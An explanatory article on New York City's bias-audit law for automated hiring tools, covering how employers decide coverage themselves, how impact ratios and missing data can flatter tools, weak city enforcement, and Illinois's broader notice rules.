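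Outsiders can count the employers that comply with the audit law but not those that break it, because employers decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. In what the researchers call null compliance, an employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may have put the report where nobody can find it, or may be breaking the law.

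The weight test is also a poor guide to what decides an application. Suppose an employer ranks people by a total in which the tool's score counts for 40 per cent and an interview for 60 per cent. The tool's scores typically vary by 20 points between applicants, while interview marks vary by only 5. The tool then changes an applicant's total by about 0.4 × 20 = 8 points and the interview by about 0.6 × 5 = 3. The ranking mostly follows the tool, yet the employer can truthfully say that the interview carries more weight and that the tool needs no audit.

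Employers have good reasons to read the definition narrowly. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, according to *Null Compliance*, while a discrimination suit based on a published audit could cost much more. The city does not require employers to act on a bad result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes, but applicants may be able to use that result against them. In December 2025 New York State expressly recognised claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, which do not require proof of intent.

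This may partly explain why the posted results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the impact ratios in the earlier study exceeded 0.8. Employers with worse figures may have kept them private or stopped using the tool, and readers cannot tell which from the published audits.

Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.84, but another 40 applicants did not state their sex and only 8 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be (50 / 140) / 0.50, or about 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data on this scale was common enough that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule even though their reported ratios pass.

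Even a complete audit would be of little use to a rejected applicant. Impact ratios compare how often a tool selects each group, not how often it is right. A program that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group. She also couldn't learn from the ratios why the tool rejected her. The notice comes closer to explaining the rejection, because it must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, but the students found even fewer notices than audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on the same project, concluded that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use either document.

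New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors rang the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 posted bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

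Those figures cover only employers that had posted something. The department has agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could reach those that posted nothing. It has since gained staff and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will investigate vigorously, with algorithmic decisions among its early priorities.

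The city has no central register of audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating one, partly because employers had been replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address. More investigators will not change the law's definition, but lawmakers could make coverage depend on something easier to check than the weight an employer gives a score. Illinois may do so. Its law on AI in employment took effect in January 2026, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes draft rules that would require notice whenever an employer uses AI to influence or facilitate a covered decision. Under that wording, the employer whose tool counted for 40 per cent of the total would have to tell applicants about it, regardless of how much the interview counted.
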